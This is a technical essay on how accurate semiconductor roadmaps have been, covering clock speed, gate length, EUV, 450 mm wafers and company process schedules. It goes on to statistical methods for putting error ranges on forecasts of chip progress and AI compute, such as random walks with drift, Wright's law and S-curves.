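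Air cooling and affordable packages could remove only about 200 watts from a processor, and the 2005 edition set a limit of 198 watts from 2008 on. Its clock-speed forecast conflicted with that limit. Between 2008 and 2020, clock speed was to rise 6.7-fold and the number of transistors per chip 16-fold. Switching power also depends on capacitance and the square of the voltage. The voltage was to fall from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, which halves its square, and transistors were to shrink to about a quarter of their length, which cuts the capacitance of each by a factor of about four. If the same share of transistors switched at each step, switching power would rise about 13-fold while the limit stayed the same. The same rough calculation with the 2007 edition's clock speeds and voltages still gives a fourfold rise, so another cut to the clock-speed forecast was likely.

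This kind of check needs no special knowledge of transistors and would have exposed the problem two years before the revision. A forecaster of AI compute can similarly check whether projected chip sales fit the projected supply of power, money and memory.

#### What engineers knew, and when

The roadmap's contributors knew about leakage before 2007. In 1995, two decades after Dennard first warned of it, Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for scaling up to 2004 that covered leakage at length and judged it manageable until then. The roadmap's 2001 edition listed leakage among the industry's main near-term challenges.

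The working groups had also revised the roadmap's clock figures once before. Up to 2000, they projected that clock speed would double with each generation, with faster transistors and dividing the work into shorter steps each contributing a factor of about 1.4. By 2001 designers were running out of ways to shorten the steps, partly because of heat, so the working groups dropped that part of the growth and kept only the gain from faster transistors, about 17% a year. The roadmap's text did not list the limit on total power as a separate reason for slower clocks until 2007.

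Even then the transistor group kept its 17% figure, while the design group stopped tying a chip's clock speed to how fast its transistors could switch. According to Frazzoli's summary of the 2020 IRDS, transistors could by then have run circuits at tens of gigahertz. But to keep chips cool enough, either clock speed or the number of transistors had to level off. Designers let clock speed level off and used the extra transistors to add parallel processor cores. This hurt AI much less than programs that must run one step after another, because most of AI's arithmetic can run in parallel.

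The engineers understood the physics but could not know whether someone would find a way around it. They had reason to hope, since they did find one for the gate insulator. A 2005 forecast that reflected this uncertainty might have given 17% growth some probability and near-zero growth a good deal more, but the tables had room for only one number per year.

### New light sources and larger wafers

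Changes that required new kinds of factory equipment mostly came late. At the SEMATECH workshops of 1987 and 1988, the lithography group listed X-rays as an option for printing 0.35-micrometre features. The industry instead adapted the light source it already had, and settled on this only in 1994. In that year's roadmap, the lithography group still predicted that the industry would eventually move away from ordinary optics, but it had no preferred replacement.

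The replacement turned out to be extreme-ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, which prints with a wavelength of 13.5 nm instead of 193 nm. When US laboratories and chip makers presented a prototype machine in 2001, they expected it to lead to commercial chips around the middle of the decade. Phones with chips made this way first went on sale in 2019. For years EUV light sources were too weak for factory use, and manufacturers kept shrinking features by other means, such as printing one layer in several passes with the old light. Forecasting a result is often safer than forecasting the technology that will deliver it. The date for EUV was off by well over a decade, while the dates for the feature sizes it was meant to enable slipped much less.

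Larger wafers, the discs of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, never arrived at all. The 1992 roadmap listed diameters of up to 400 mm from 1998 on. The 1994 edition settled on 300 mm, and factories began to adopt that size in volume in 2001. The next step was to be 450 mm, with 2.25 times the area:

| Edition | First year listed for 450 mm wafers |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 2013 |
| 2005 | 2012 |
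| 2007 | 2012, alongside 300 mm |

Nobody makes chips in volume on 450 mm wafers today. The 2001 edition already said it was far from clear that the usual way of growing silicon crystals would work at that size. The larger obstacle was probably the cost of redesigning nearly every machine in a factory, which equipment makers would have had to pay long before they sold any of the new machines. Frazzoli also cites the 2020 IRDS as saying that EUV lowers costs enough to reduce the benefit of switching. The predicted date stayed at 2012 or 2013 through three full editions, which gave readers little warning that the switch might never happen.

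### Forecasts or targets?

How harshly to judge these errors depends on whether the numbers were meant as forecasts or targets, and the documents support both readings. The 2001 ITRS says in its foreword that it predicts the industry's main trends, and elsewhere it calls its tables the "best current estimate" of research needs. But according to the introduction, the contributors worked "in the spirit of a challenge", asking what the industry would have to develop to stay on Moore's law, and it is "a serious mistake" to treat every number as sure to come true. The summary tables were also meant as a "top-down business incentive" to stop the working groups from becoming too conservative.

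Sebastian Nickel investigated whether the industry had foreseen the end of rising clock speeds. He emailed several insiders to ask whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the problem, or whether the committees had kept ambitious targets until they had to abandon them. Most of the replies explained the transistor physics instead. Robert Dennard came closest to answering. He wrote that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

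Nickel took from this that a sensible bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. That seems right and explains much about the roadmap. An equipment supplier loses some money if it is ready a year too early, but it may lose its customers if it is a year too late. It can therefore be right for the supplier to plan for a date that has a 30% chance of being correct, even though that date is a poor median forecast for anyone else.

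The evidence suggests that the clock-speed numbers were targets. Imai's slides give 17% a year as the goal for improving transistor speed. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) describes modelled transistor projections driven by targets for performance and leakage. The groups started from the goal and worked out what sort of transistor would meet it. In 2005 that goal was also applied to the clock speed of whole chips, where readers could easily take it for a prediction.

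Other rows, such as supply voltage, look more like forecasts. The 2001 edition had high-performance processors running on as little as 0.5 volts by 2013. The 2005 edition moved this to some time after 2018, and the 2007 edition to after 2022. Nickel counted supply voltage among the numbers that became much more pessimistic in 2007, but for high-performance chips the larger change had come by 2005. So when the working groups published their highest clock speeds ever, they had already accepted that voltage would hardly fall. This makes the clock figures harder to defend, whether or not they were meant as forecasts.

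Some people go further and argue that the roadmap made itself come true. The glossary of the 2007 ITRS mentions the view that Moore's law is a "self-fulfilling" prophecy. This is plausible because a new generation of chips needs lithography machines, chemicals, masks and test equipment at the same time, and each supplier will invest only if it expects the others to be ready. A shared date gives each supplier a reason to expect that. Chip makers also knew that their competitors were reading the same roadmap, which gave them a reason to try to beat it.

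The record supports only a weak version of the claim that the roadmaps set the industry's pace. Moore's law had held for more than 25 years before the first roadmap, so the industry did not need one to keep pace. Feature sizes in the 1990s arrived years ahead of the published dates, so those dates were not setting the pace. Clock speed missed its targets because of heat, a physical limit that coordination could not remove. The 450 mm wafer is the most telling case because it depended on coordination more than anything else in the tables, yet a date in the roadmap was not enough to bring it about. The roadmap probably helped suppliers prepare for things that were physically possible and worth paying for. It may have brought some of them forward by a year or two, but nobody can observe the same industry without a roadmap, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

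### The record since 2015

The IRDS uses a more conservative measure of progress than the companies do. Its long-standing definition is based on the half-pitch, which is half the distance at which the metal wires repeat. By that definition, the "5 nm" chips of 2020 belonged to the 18 nm generation. The 2011 ITRS records a similar mismatch in 2003, when companies announced "90 nm" chips with a half-pitch of 110 to 120 nm.

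By the stricter measure, the roadmap contributors' long-range forecasts of wire spacing were surprisingly good, though they overestimated the clock speed of 2020 by a factor of 15. The 2005 and 2007 editions both listed a half-pitch of 18 nm for 2018, 11 to 13 years ahead, and the industry reached it about two years late. The 2011 edition was less accurate despite being later. Its trend would have reached 18 nm between 2016 and 2017, an error of three to four years. These comparisons are slightly loose because the editions did not always measure the same layer of wires.

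The 2020 IRDS also predicted that the industry would move, from about 2022, to transistors whose gate surrounds the channel on all sides. Samsung started producing them in June 2022, and Intel and TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, followed in 2025. The forecast was about right for Samsung and three years early for the other two. Roadmap dates are meant for the first companies to adopt a technology, so the forecast counts as a success, but it is less useful for AI compute because TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips.

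For near-term forecasts, the companies' own announcements have become as important as the shared roadmap. Their records differ a great deal.

| Process | Date announced in advance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Intel 10 nm | 2016 | Volume production in 2019 |
| Intel 7 nm, later renamed Intel 4 | 2021 | First PC processors in December 2023 |
| Intel 18A | Ready for manufacturing in the second half of 2024 | First processors shipped in late 2025 |
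| TSMC 3 nm | Second half of 2022 | Volume production in December 2022 |
| TSMC 2 nm | 2025 | Volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 |

Intel attributed much of the 10 nm delay to its goal of fitting 2.7 times as many transistors per unit of area in a single step, without EUV. The company revised the date several times, usually by about a year, so each slip looked modest while the total delay grew to three years. The entry for 18A somewhat exaggerates the delay, because a process can be ready for manufacturing before the first products ship.

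TSMC met both of its dates, but the time between its process generations is growing. Volume production of its 5 nm process began in the second quarter of 2020, about two years after 7 nm. The step to 3 nm took more than two and a half years, and the step to 2 nm took three. A company can meet every date and still slow down by planning longer intervals or smaller gains, so the interval between generations and the gain in each deserve at least as much of a forecaster's attention as whether processes arrive on schedule.

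Executives' general statements about the trend are of little help. A SemiAnalysis post sponsored by the equipment maker Nova compares several. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, predicted that the company would match or beat Moore's law for the next decade, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the law was no longer possible. Gelsinger was trying to win back customers after years of delays, and Huang sells chips whose gains come largely from design. Dated commitments to specific processes are much more informative, because outsiders can check them and work out how late each company tends to be.

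## Turning roadmap revisions into an error range

Each roadmap edition is a separate forecast of many of the same years, so its revisions are data on how wrong such forecasts tend to be. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one metric and check that its definition stayed the same.
2. List the value each edition gave for the same target year.
3. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio between successive editions (the revision) and between each forecast and the outcome (the log error).
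4. Sort the log errors by how many years ahead each forecast was.

On this scale, a forecast of double the actual value and a forecast of half of it have errors of the same size, 0.69. An error of 0.1 is about 10%, and an error of 1.1 is a factor of three. Below, a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic, whether it put a speed too high or a length too low.

### Clock speed by edition

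The 1999 edition extends the series further back. *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the industry's 2000 update, reprints that edition's clock speeds: 3.5 GHz for 2005, 6 for 2008, 10 for 2011 and 13.5 for 2014. The 1999 figures in the table are interpolations that assume constant growth. The 2001 values come from *ITRS-2001 Overview*, a set of slides by Kahng (2002), the chair of the roadmap's design group.

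| Edition | Forecast for 2010 | Revision (log) | Forecast for 2013 | Revision (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8.4 GHz | – | 12.2 GHz | – |
| 2001 | 11.5 GHz | +0.31 | 19.3 GHz | +0.46 |
| 2005 | 15.1 GHz | +0.27 | 23.0 GHz | +0.17 |
| 2007 | 5.9 GHz | −0.94 | 7.3 GHz | −1.14 |
| Outcome | about 4 GHz | −0.38 | about 4 GHz | −0.61 |

The oldest forecast was more accurate than the two that followed it. The 1999 edition's forecast for 2010 was too high by a factor of 2.1, while the 2005 edition's was too high by a factor of 3.8, even though its contributors had six more years of evidence.

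The outcome, 4 GHz, is a round figure. The fastest common processors ran at roughly 3 to 5 GHz throughout the period, and using 3 or 5 GHz instead would shift each error by less than 0.3. A more careful study would set a rule in advance for which chips to use. *CPU clock speed*, a web page that tracks processors by manufacturing process, uses the last chip made in each process, because introductory speeds depend more on the market.

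The next table sorts the log errors by years ahead, with an outcome of 4 GHz up to 2016 and 5 GHz from 2020.

| Years ahead | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 8–9 | 0.41 | 1.06 | 1.75 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 11–13 | 0.92 | 1.58 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 1.25 |
| 15 | 1.22 | 1.97 | 2.68 | 1.05 | 1.60 |

The median error is about 0.1 per year ahead, as it would be if the growth rate were about ten percentage points too high. The 2005 edition also had the wrong starting level. Its value for 2007, only two years ahead, was too high by 0.84, or a factor of 2.3. Separating these two parts of the error is useful because an outsider can check the starting level within a year or two by comparing it with chips on sale.

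The growth rates can be compared in the same way:

| Growth per year | Where it comes from | Factor over ten years | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.2% | 2005 edition | 4.9× | 1.59 |
| 8% | 2007 edition | 2.2× | 0.77 |
| 4% | 2011 edition | 1.5× | 0.39 |
| 1.7% | Outcome, 4 GHz in 2007 to 5 GHz in 2020 | 1.2× | 0.17 |

The cut from 17.2% to 8% lowers a ten-year forecast by 0.82, a factor of 2.3. The cut from 8% to 4% lowers it by another 0.38, a factor of 1.5. The three growth rates alone give ten-year errors of 1.42, 0.60 and 0.22 relative to the outcome.

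### Converting years of delay into a factor

Errors in gate length are usually given as delays in years. The 2001 edition scheduled a physical gate of 25 nm for 2007, and the industry reached it in about 2011, four years late. Multiplying a delay by the rate of progress per year converts it into a log error. The plan for those years was to shrink gates to 0.71 times their length every three years, a log rate of 0.116 a year. A four-year delay at that rate is a log error of 0.46, or a factor of 1.6.

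This is the error in 2011, when the planned gate length was 16 nm and real gates were near 25 nm. The error was smaller in 2007, when the forecast was 25 nm and real gates were about 32 nm, according to the 2011 ITRS. That forecast was wrong by 0.25, or a factor of 1.3. The two errors differ because real gates shrank at only about half the planned rate between 2007 and 2011. The planned rate gives the error on the date the target is reached, and the actual rate gives the error on the date promised. Either rate is fine if the forecaster uses the same one throughout.

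Some targets are never reached. For the 450 mm wafer, due in 2012, a forecaster in 2026 can record only that the delay is at least 14 years. Leaving such cases out would make the roadmaps look more accurate than they were.

The gate-length figures also show that a forecast can be wrong about the present. The 2007 ITRS listed 25 nm for 2007, an error of 0.25 at zero years ahead. The 2001, 2005 and 2007 editions all listed the same gate lengths, and the working groups corrected them only in 2008 and 2009. A number may stay the same through several editions just because nobody has checked it, so an error range should not start at zero.

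### Do revisions predict later revisions?

If a forecast already uses all the available information, today's revision should give no clue to the direction of the next one. If it did, the forecasters could have made the next change today. This can be tested by fitting

next revision = a + b × current revision + noise

to a series of forecasts for the same target. For efficient forecasts, a and b are both zero. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, so the forecasters adjusted too slowly. A negative b means that they overreacted.

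Suppose each edition closes a share k of the gap between the forecast and the truth. Then b is 1 − k, and a revision of size R leaves a further R × (1 − k)/k to come. The cuts to forecast clock-speed growth fit this pattern well. The 2007 edition closed 58% of the gap between the old growth rate and the eventual one, and the 2011 edition closed 63% of what remained. With k at 0.6, a reader in 2007 would have expected the next edition to cut forecast growth from 8% to about 4.5%, and it was cut to 4%. But this value of k comes from hindsight, and in 2007 there was only one cut from which to estimate it.

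The forecasts for fixed years give a less clear result. They rose twice, then fell sharply, and the outcome was lower still. Fitting the equation without the constant gives a b of about 0.2 for the 2010 target and 0.4 for 2013, but each estimate uses only three pairs of revisions, too few to support a conclusion. The test can detect slow adjustment, but it can't predict when revisions will change direction. In 2005, a reader who expected revisions to continue in the same direction would have predicted another increase, just before the largest cut in the series.

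Memory chips are a clearer case of slow adjustment. From 1999 on, forecasters predicted in successive editions that features would soon return to shrinking on a three-year cycle, but they kept shrinking faster. The forecast date for 45 nm features moved from about 2012 in the 1999 edition to 2010 in the 2001 edition, and the industry reached them in 2009. Kahng added to the 2001 version of this prediction, "so we have said before". The forecasters were slow to adjust to both good news about feature sizes and bad news about clock speed. After a chip forecast is revised, it seems sensible to move the median a little further in the same direction without narrowing the range.

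### Correcting for ambitious targets

The clock-speed numbers were probably targets, so some of the error reflects ambition. In July 2005 Bob Doering, a member of the roadmap committee, called that year's proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005).

The size of the correction depends on how ambitious the targets were. Suppose a committee picks a clock speed that the industry has a 30% chance of reaching. If the uncertainty is lognormal with spread σ, that speed lies 0.52σ above the median on the logarithmic scale. With σ at 0.5, a plausible figure for nine years ahead, the correction is 0.26, or a factor of 1.3. The median clock-speed error nine years ahead was 0.94. Ambition probably accounts for a minor part of this error, because it could explain all of it only if the committee had picked speeds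 with about a 3% chance of being reached.

The roadmap contributors' range of scenarios was too narrow to include what happened. Kahng plots their pessimistic scenario from the 2000 update, in which designers find no new ways to raise clock speed beyond shrinking the transistors. Speed then doubles every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, reaching 9.6 GHz in 2014. This was closer than the 13.5 GHz in the 1999 edition, but still more than twice the real figure.

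Ambitious targets don't always turn out too optimistic. For memory features, the 2000 update used the "most aggressive" of three scenarios, which put 90 nm in 2004 and, at a three-year pace, 45 nm in 2010. The 2011 ITRS dates them to 2005 and 2009, so the scenario was a year too early for 90 nm and a year too late for 45 nm. Competition may have helped, since the 2005 ITRS notes that companies often treat its numbers as targets to reach "ahead of schedule". The correction therefore has to be estimated separately for each metric, not by subtracting the clock-speed bias from every chip forecast.

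### Correcting for changed definitions

Changing how a quantity is defined can change how accurate a forecast of it appears. The 1999 edition implied a gate length of about 51 nm in 2007. At the time, the printed gate and the finished gate were the same length. The 2011 ITRS gives two lengths for 2007, about 54 nm as printed and 32 nm after trimming. The 1999 forecast was almost exact for the printed length but too cautious by 0.46 for the finished length. When the right comparison is unclear, as it is here, keeping both errors is better than picking one.

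The definition of "production" also changed. At first it required only volume output from two companies, but from 2003 it also required customers to have approved the product. Data collected under the stricter definition moved the date for 130 nm memory from 2001 to 2002, and later surveys moved the date for 90 nm from 2004 to 2005. At the pace of those years, one year corresponds to about 0.15 in feature size, so differences smaller than that mean little.

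### Correcting for memorable failures

People remember the clock-speed forecasts because they failed so badly. It is fairer to sample several rows from one edition, choosing them before looking at the outcomes. The table compares five of the 2001 edition's values for 2007 with later figures, mostly from the 2007 and 2011 editions.

| Row | 2001 forecast for 2007 | Later figure for 2007 | Log error |
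|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half-pitch | 65 nm | 68 nm | 0.05 |
| Logic half-pitch | 65 nm | 76 nm | 0.16 |
| Physical gate length | 25 nm | 32 nm | 0.25 |
| Supply voltage | 0.7 V | 1.1 V | 0.45 |
| Clock speed | 6.7 GHz | about 4 GHz | 0.52 |

The median error is 0.25, a factor of 1.3. The clock-speed error is about twice as large, so using clock speed alone would exaggerate how wrong the roadmap usually was six years ahead. The roadmap was too optimistic in all five cases, although the logic half-pitch is a loose comparison because its definition changed in 2005. These five are also among the rows that people discuss most, so a full study would include the rest of the summary tables.

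### How many independent cases there are

The clock-speed errors fill 16 cells in the table above, but they are nowhere near 16 independent cases. All but one of the cells are positive for much the same reason, since clock speed stopped rising and none of the editions allowed for that fully. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry as much information about the average error as

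n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 16 cells and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 1.2. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 1.9. The value of ρ is a guess, but more editions and target years would hardly help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ. A forecaster who treated the 16 cells as independent would get a margin of error on the average about 3.6 times too narrow, if the true correlation is 0.8.

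The same applies across rows. Supply voltage and clock speed both missed their targets because of leakage, so those two misses are largely one event, and gate length is probably part of it too.

Counting episodes is more honest than counting cells. The roadmap history contains perhaps five:

- the early arrival of small features in the 1990s
- the overestimate of memory chip size
- the end of falling voltages, with its effect on clock speed
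- the slightly late wire spacing of the 2010s
- the late or abandoned changes of factory equipment

Another analyst might count four or eight.

### An error range for a single chip metric

For a single chip metric ten years ahead, these episodes support a range from about a third to about twice the forecast value. The lower end comes from the 2001 edition's forecast of clock speed in 2010, which was 2.9 times too high. The upper end comes from the 1994 edition's forecast for 120–130 nm features, which arrived two or three years earlier than predicted. That is an error of 0.23 to 0.35 in the natural log of feature length and twice that in the log of density, because features shrink in both directions, so density was 1.6 to 2 times what the forecast implied.

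Treating this as an 80% range is a judgment, and the true range could be wider. The 1992 forecast of memory chip capacity 15 years ahead was too high by a factor of eight. The range should also allow for abrupt breaks, since one new edition cut the clock speed expected for 2020 to a sixth of the previous figure.

The record is much less useful for estimating the probability of a stall. One of the five episodes ended the growth of a major performance metric. If we initially assume that every frequency is equally likely, one case in five gives a 90% interval of about 6% to 58% for how often such a break happens. That interval applies only to individual chip metrics over a decade or more. Total AI compute also depends on how much companies spend, which the roadmaps did not cover.

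### Growth by other routes

Computing performance kept growing after clock speed stopped, which is a serious objection to using clock speed as a guide to compute. The 2007 ITRS splits a processor's performance into clock speed and instructions completed per cycle. It notes that architecture and software were by then supplying gains that had once come from shrinking transistors. The 2001 edition's contributors had already seen the advantage of several slower cores. According to Kahng, a more elaborate core took two to three times the area of its predecessor for only 50% more performance, while using more cores at lower speed and voltage saved power overall.

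Transistor density turned out close to the roadmap's forecast. The 2007 ITRS predicted 72 million transistors per square millimetre for high-performance processors in 2020. Nvidia's A100, released that year, has about 66 million, so the forecast was about 9% too high after 13 years. The clock-speed forecast for the same year was too high by a factor of 2.5. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips grew 1.62× a year over almost the same period, which amounts to more than a hundredfold increase in ten years.

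The objection is largely right, and a forecast of AI compute should not include the full clock-speed error. When designers can replace one source of growth with another, a shortfall in the first tends to come with a gain in the second, so the errors partly cancel. The low end of a range based on single metrics is therefore probably too pessimistic for total chip performance, though it is hard to tell by how much from one example. Getting around the clock-speed stall depended on rising transistor counts and on AI arithmetic that can run in parallel, and the next obstacle could affect transistor counts.

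## Extrapolating a trend with tested error bars

The evidence on roadmap errors comes from one industry and perhaps five independent episodes. Extrapolation by a fixed rule is easier to test, because anyone can apply the same rule to past data on many technologies and measure the errors. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for 53 technologies. It derives a formula for how large the errors should be and compares it with the errors of thousands of hindcasts.

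### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's unit cost. The model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation K, the volatility. The drift is negative if costs are falling. Shocks are permanent: if a shortage raises the cost by 20% this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost. The more common method fits a straight line through the logarithms and treats the same rise as a temporary departure. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used fitted lines, and their forecast of solar costs began with a sudden drop because recent costs had been above the line. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

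To forecast τ years ahead, the method takes the latest value and adds the average past change, μ̂, once for each year. Over a window of m yearly changes, that average is (last value − first value)/m, so only the two end points affect it. The forecast error is then

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

The future shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes and has a variance of K²/m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total variance is K²A, with

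A = τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future random shocks, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the trend. It grows faster with the horizon and exceeds the τ term once the horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, and a short window can make a technology look steadier than it is. The error divided by the estimated K and by √A therefore follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. A 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the median under the bell curve, compared with 1.69 under the t distribution with 37 past changes and 2.13 with five.

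### Allowing for runs of good and bad years

In real cost data, a good year tends to follow a good year. Farmer and Lafond replace the shock n(t) with v(t) + θv(t − 1), so that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. A positive θ means that shocks partly repeat instead of cancelling, and long-range errors are larger. The point forecast stays the same, but the variance becomes K²A*/(1 + θ²), with

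A* = −2θ + [1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²] × A

For long windows and horizons, this roughly multiplies the original variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). The multiplier is 1.9 when θ = 0.63, the value that best matched the hindcasts.

### What the hindcasts showed

Farmer and Lafond forecast from every possible past year, each time using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 looked no more than 20 years ahead. They chose such a short window to get many tests, not because it forecasts best. They divided each error by the technology's volatility and by the formula's growth factor, which put the errors for milk and DNA sequencing on the same scale. If the model were right, all the scaled errors would follow one Student t distribution.

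With the autocorrelation parameter θ set to 0.63, squared errors grew with the horizon nearly as the formula predicts. About one in five simulated data sets of the same size deviated from the predicted curve as much as the real data did. Without autocorrelation, the predicted squared errors were about half as large as the actual ones. At horizons beyond 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, but few series are long enough to test this.

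The value of θ is less certain. Estimating it separately for each technology and averaging gave about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the hindcasts, so the higher value partly corrects for whatever else the model leaves out.

The number of independent tests is also much smaller than 6,391, because the forecasts overlap and long series produce more of them. US milk alone supplies about a fifth of the forecasts up to 20 years ahead, according to the formula for the number of possible forecasts. The four computer-hardware series supply about a sixth, nearly all from transistors and memory chips. Farmer and Lafond found that the pattern held when they weighted every technology equally or dropped a random half of them. The result is good evidence about technologies in general, but weaker evidence about chips.

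Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster were less predictable. Volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, a line that explains 87% of the variation in volatility. Milk had a yearly drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. A forecaster can use this line to check a volatility that looks suspiciously low. Since volatility rises roughly in proportion to drift, fast technologies have wider forecast ranges but aren't much more likely to make no progress.

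### A worked example with transistors

The transistor series has 38 years of data, so m = 37. Its drift is −0.50 and its volatility is 0.24. Ten years ahead, the median fall in cost is exp(10 × 0.50), or about 150-fold. Without autocorrelation:

1. A = 10 + 100/37 = 12.7.
2. The standard deviation is 0.24 × √12.7 = 0.86.
3. The 90% range extends 1.69 × 0.86 = 1.44 either side of the median on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 4.2.
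4. The range for the improvement is therefore about 35× to 630×.

Autocorrelation widens the range:

| θ | Variance divided by K² | Standard deviation | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 0.86 | 35× to 630× |
| 0.25 | 18.0 | 1.02 | 27× to 830× |
| 0.63 | 22.9 | 1.15 | 21× to 1,030× |

Because the record is so long, uncertainty about the trend contributes only about a fifth of the variance in the first row. The example illustrates the formula and isn't a forecast for AI chips. Their price-performance has improved by a factor of about 1.35 a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.30. The line relating volatility to drift would imply a volatility of 0.40 for transistors. Their actual volatility was lower, so their progress was unusually steady for its pace.

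### AI compute with five years of data

AI chip sales before the 2023 surge came from a much smaller market, so only a few years are comparable. If a forecaster has five yearly changes and looks five years ahead, then A = 5 + 25/5 = 10, and half the variance comes from not knowing the trend. For a forecast ten years ahead, that share is two-thirds.

Quarterly data improve the estimate of volatility but hardly improve the estimate of drift, which depends only on the first and last points and is more precise the more years there are between them. The end points therefore need special care. If the latest figure is 20% too high, the forecast starts 20% too high and also uses too steep a trend. With a five-year window, the forecast for five years ahead is 44% too high.

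No long series of yearly AI chip sales exists for estimating volatility, so we use production figures for older chips as a stand-in. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) lists a volatility of 0.16 for the yearly growth of transistor production and 0.25 for memory chips. The table applies the formula to made-up five-year histories based on these figures.

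| Past five years | θ | Median after five years | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year, volatility 0.16 | 0 | 98× | 33× to 290× |
| 2.5× a year, volatility 0.25 | 0 | 98× | 18× to 530× |
| 2.5× a year, volatility 0.25 | 0.63 | 98× | 11× to 840× |
| Four years at 2.5×, one at 6× | 0 | 230× | 17× to 3,300× |

The last row includes a year like 2023, which raises the median by a factor of 2.4 and the upper end by a factor of six but barely changes the lower end. The third row is approximate because the formula for autocorrelated shocks is inaccurate for windows as short as five years.

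Epoch AI's interval of 2.7× to 4.1× a year compounds to about 140× to 1,160× over five years, so its upper end is eight times its lower end. The same ratio is nine for the range in the first row and 29 or more for the ranges in the other rows.

The choice of distribution matters most in the tails. A slowdown here means less than tenfold growth in five years. With a volatility of 0.25 and no autocorrelation, the chance of a slowdown is about 2% on the Student t curve and 0.2% on the bell curve. With θ at 0.63, it is about 4%. These figures assume that the next five years will resemble the last five apart from random shocks, so they are better read as minimums.

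### From unit costs to totals

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on unit costs, but total compute also depends on how much buyers spend. Their exploratory work suggests that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. For example, they note that a forecast for nuclear power made in 1980 from production alone would have been far more optimistic than one made today.

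Some evidence supports using the method anyway. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one of their 62 data sets, though the fit ranged from very good to rather poor. Lafond and colleagues' figures show that the production of transistors and memory chips was steadier than their cost. For most of the other technologies, production was more volatile than cost. Wind turbines are an extreme case, with a volatility of 0.57 for production and 0.05 for cost.

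The larger problem is that totals eventually level off. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, hindcast the spread of 120 mature technologies with a curve in which the yearly growth rate is

k × [1 − (Y/L)^(2/3)]

where Y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate. From a starting point at 5% of the ceiling, the median forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even decades ahead. However, the forecast ranges were too narrow at the upper end, and Wagenvoort had to widen them before applying the method to solar and wind power.

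While a technology is still growing exponentially, the data give almost no information about its ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, the formula gives a growth rate only 14% below its initial value. If AI compute had started at 2.5× a year, the rate would have fallen by 0.12 on the logarithmic scale, half a typical yearly shock at a volatility of 0.25. For solar power, which Wagenvoort puts at between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level, he gives a 90% range for output in 2050 of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. The same group's working paper, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026), has nearly the same median but a range of 18 to 290. If the upper end can move that much between two versions of one method, an S-curve fitted to AI compute would mostly reflect the forecaster's prior assumptions about the ceiling.

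The sample is also biased towards successful technologies, since Wagenvoort included only those that had come close to their estimated ceiling. Sales and stocks need separate curves. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) argues that forecasters should not treat cumulative stocks, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable.

The random walk is therefore best suited to chip price-performance, which is close to what Farmer and Lafond tested. Forecasters can also use it as a baseline for total compute over a few years, but nobody has shown that its error bars hold there. Over longer periods, it seems better to forecast spending separately, because budgets have limits that can't be seen in past growth rates. The forecasts for spending and price-performance add on a logarithmic scale, and so do their variances if the errors are independent. The errors may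 not be independent, because a rush to buy can raise chip prices and cheaper chips can attract more spending.

### Extrapolating on cumulative production

The main alternative to extrapolating on time is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft costs. It states that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

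For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimate ω at −0.85, which means that each doubling cut the cost by about 45%.

They tested the law on 51 technologies with almost the same procedure as in the earlier study. They related the yearly change in cost to the yearly change in cumulative production, and the variance of the error became

σ² × [τ + (sum of future growth)² / (sum of squared past growth)]

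where σ is the volatility that production leaves unexplained and growth is the yearly logarithmic change in cumulative production. If that growth is constant, the bracket reduces to τ + τ²/m, exactly as before.

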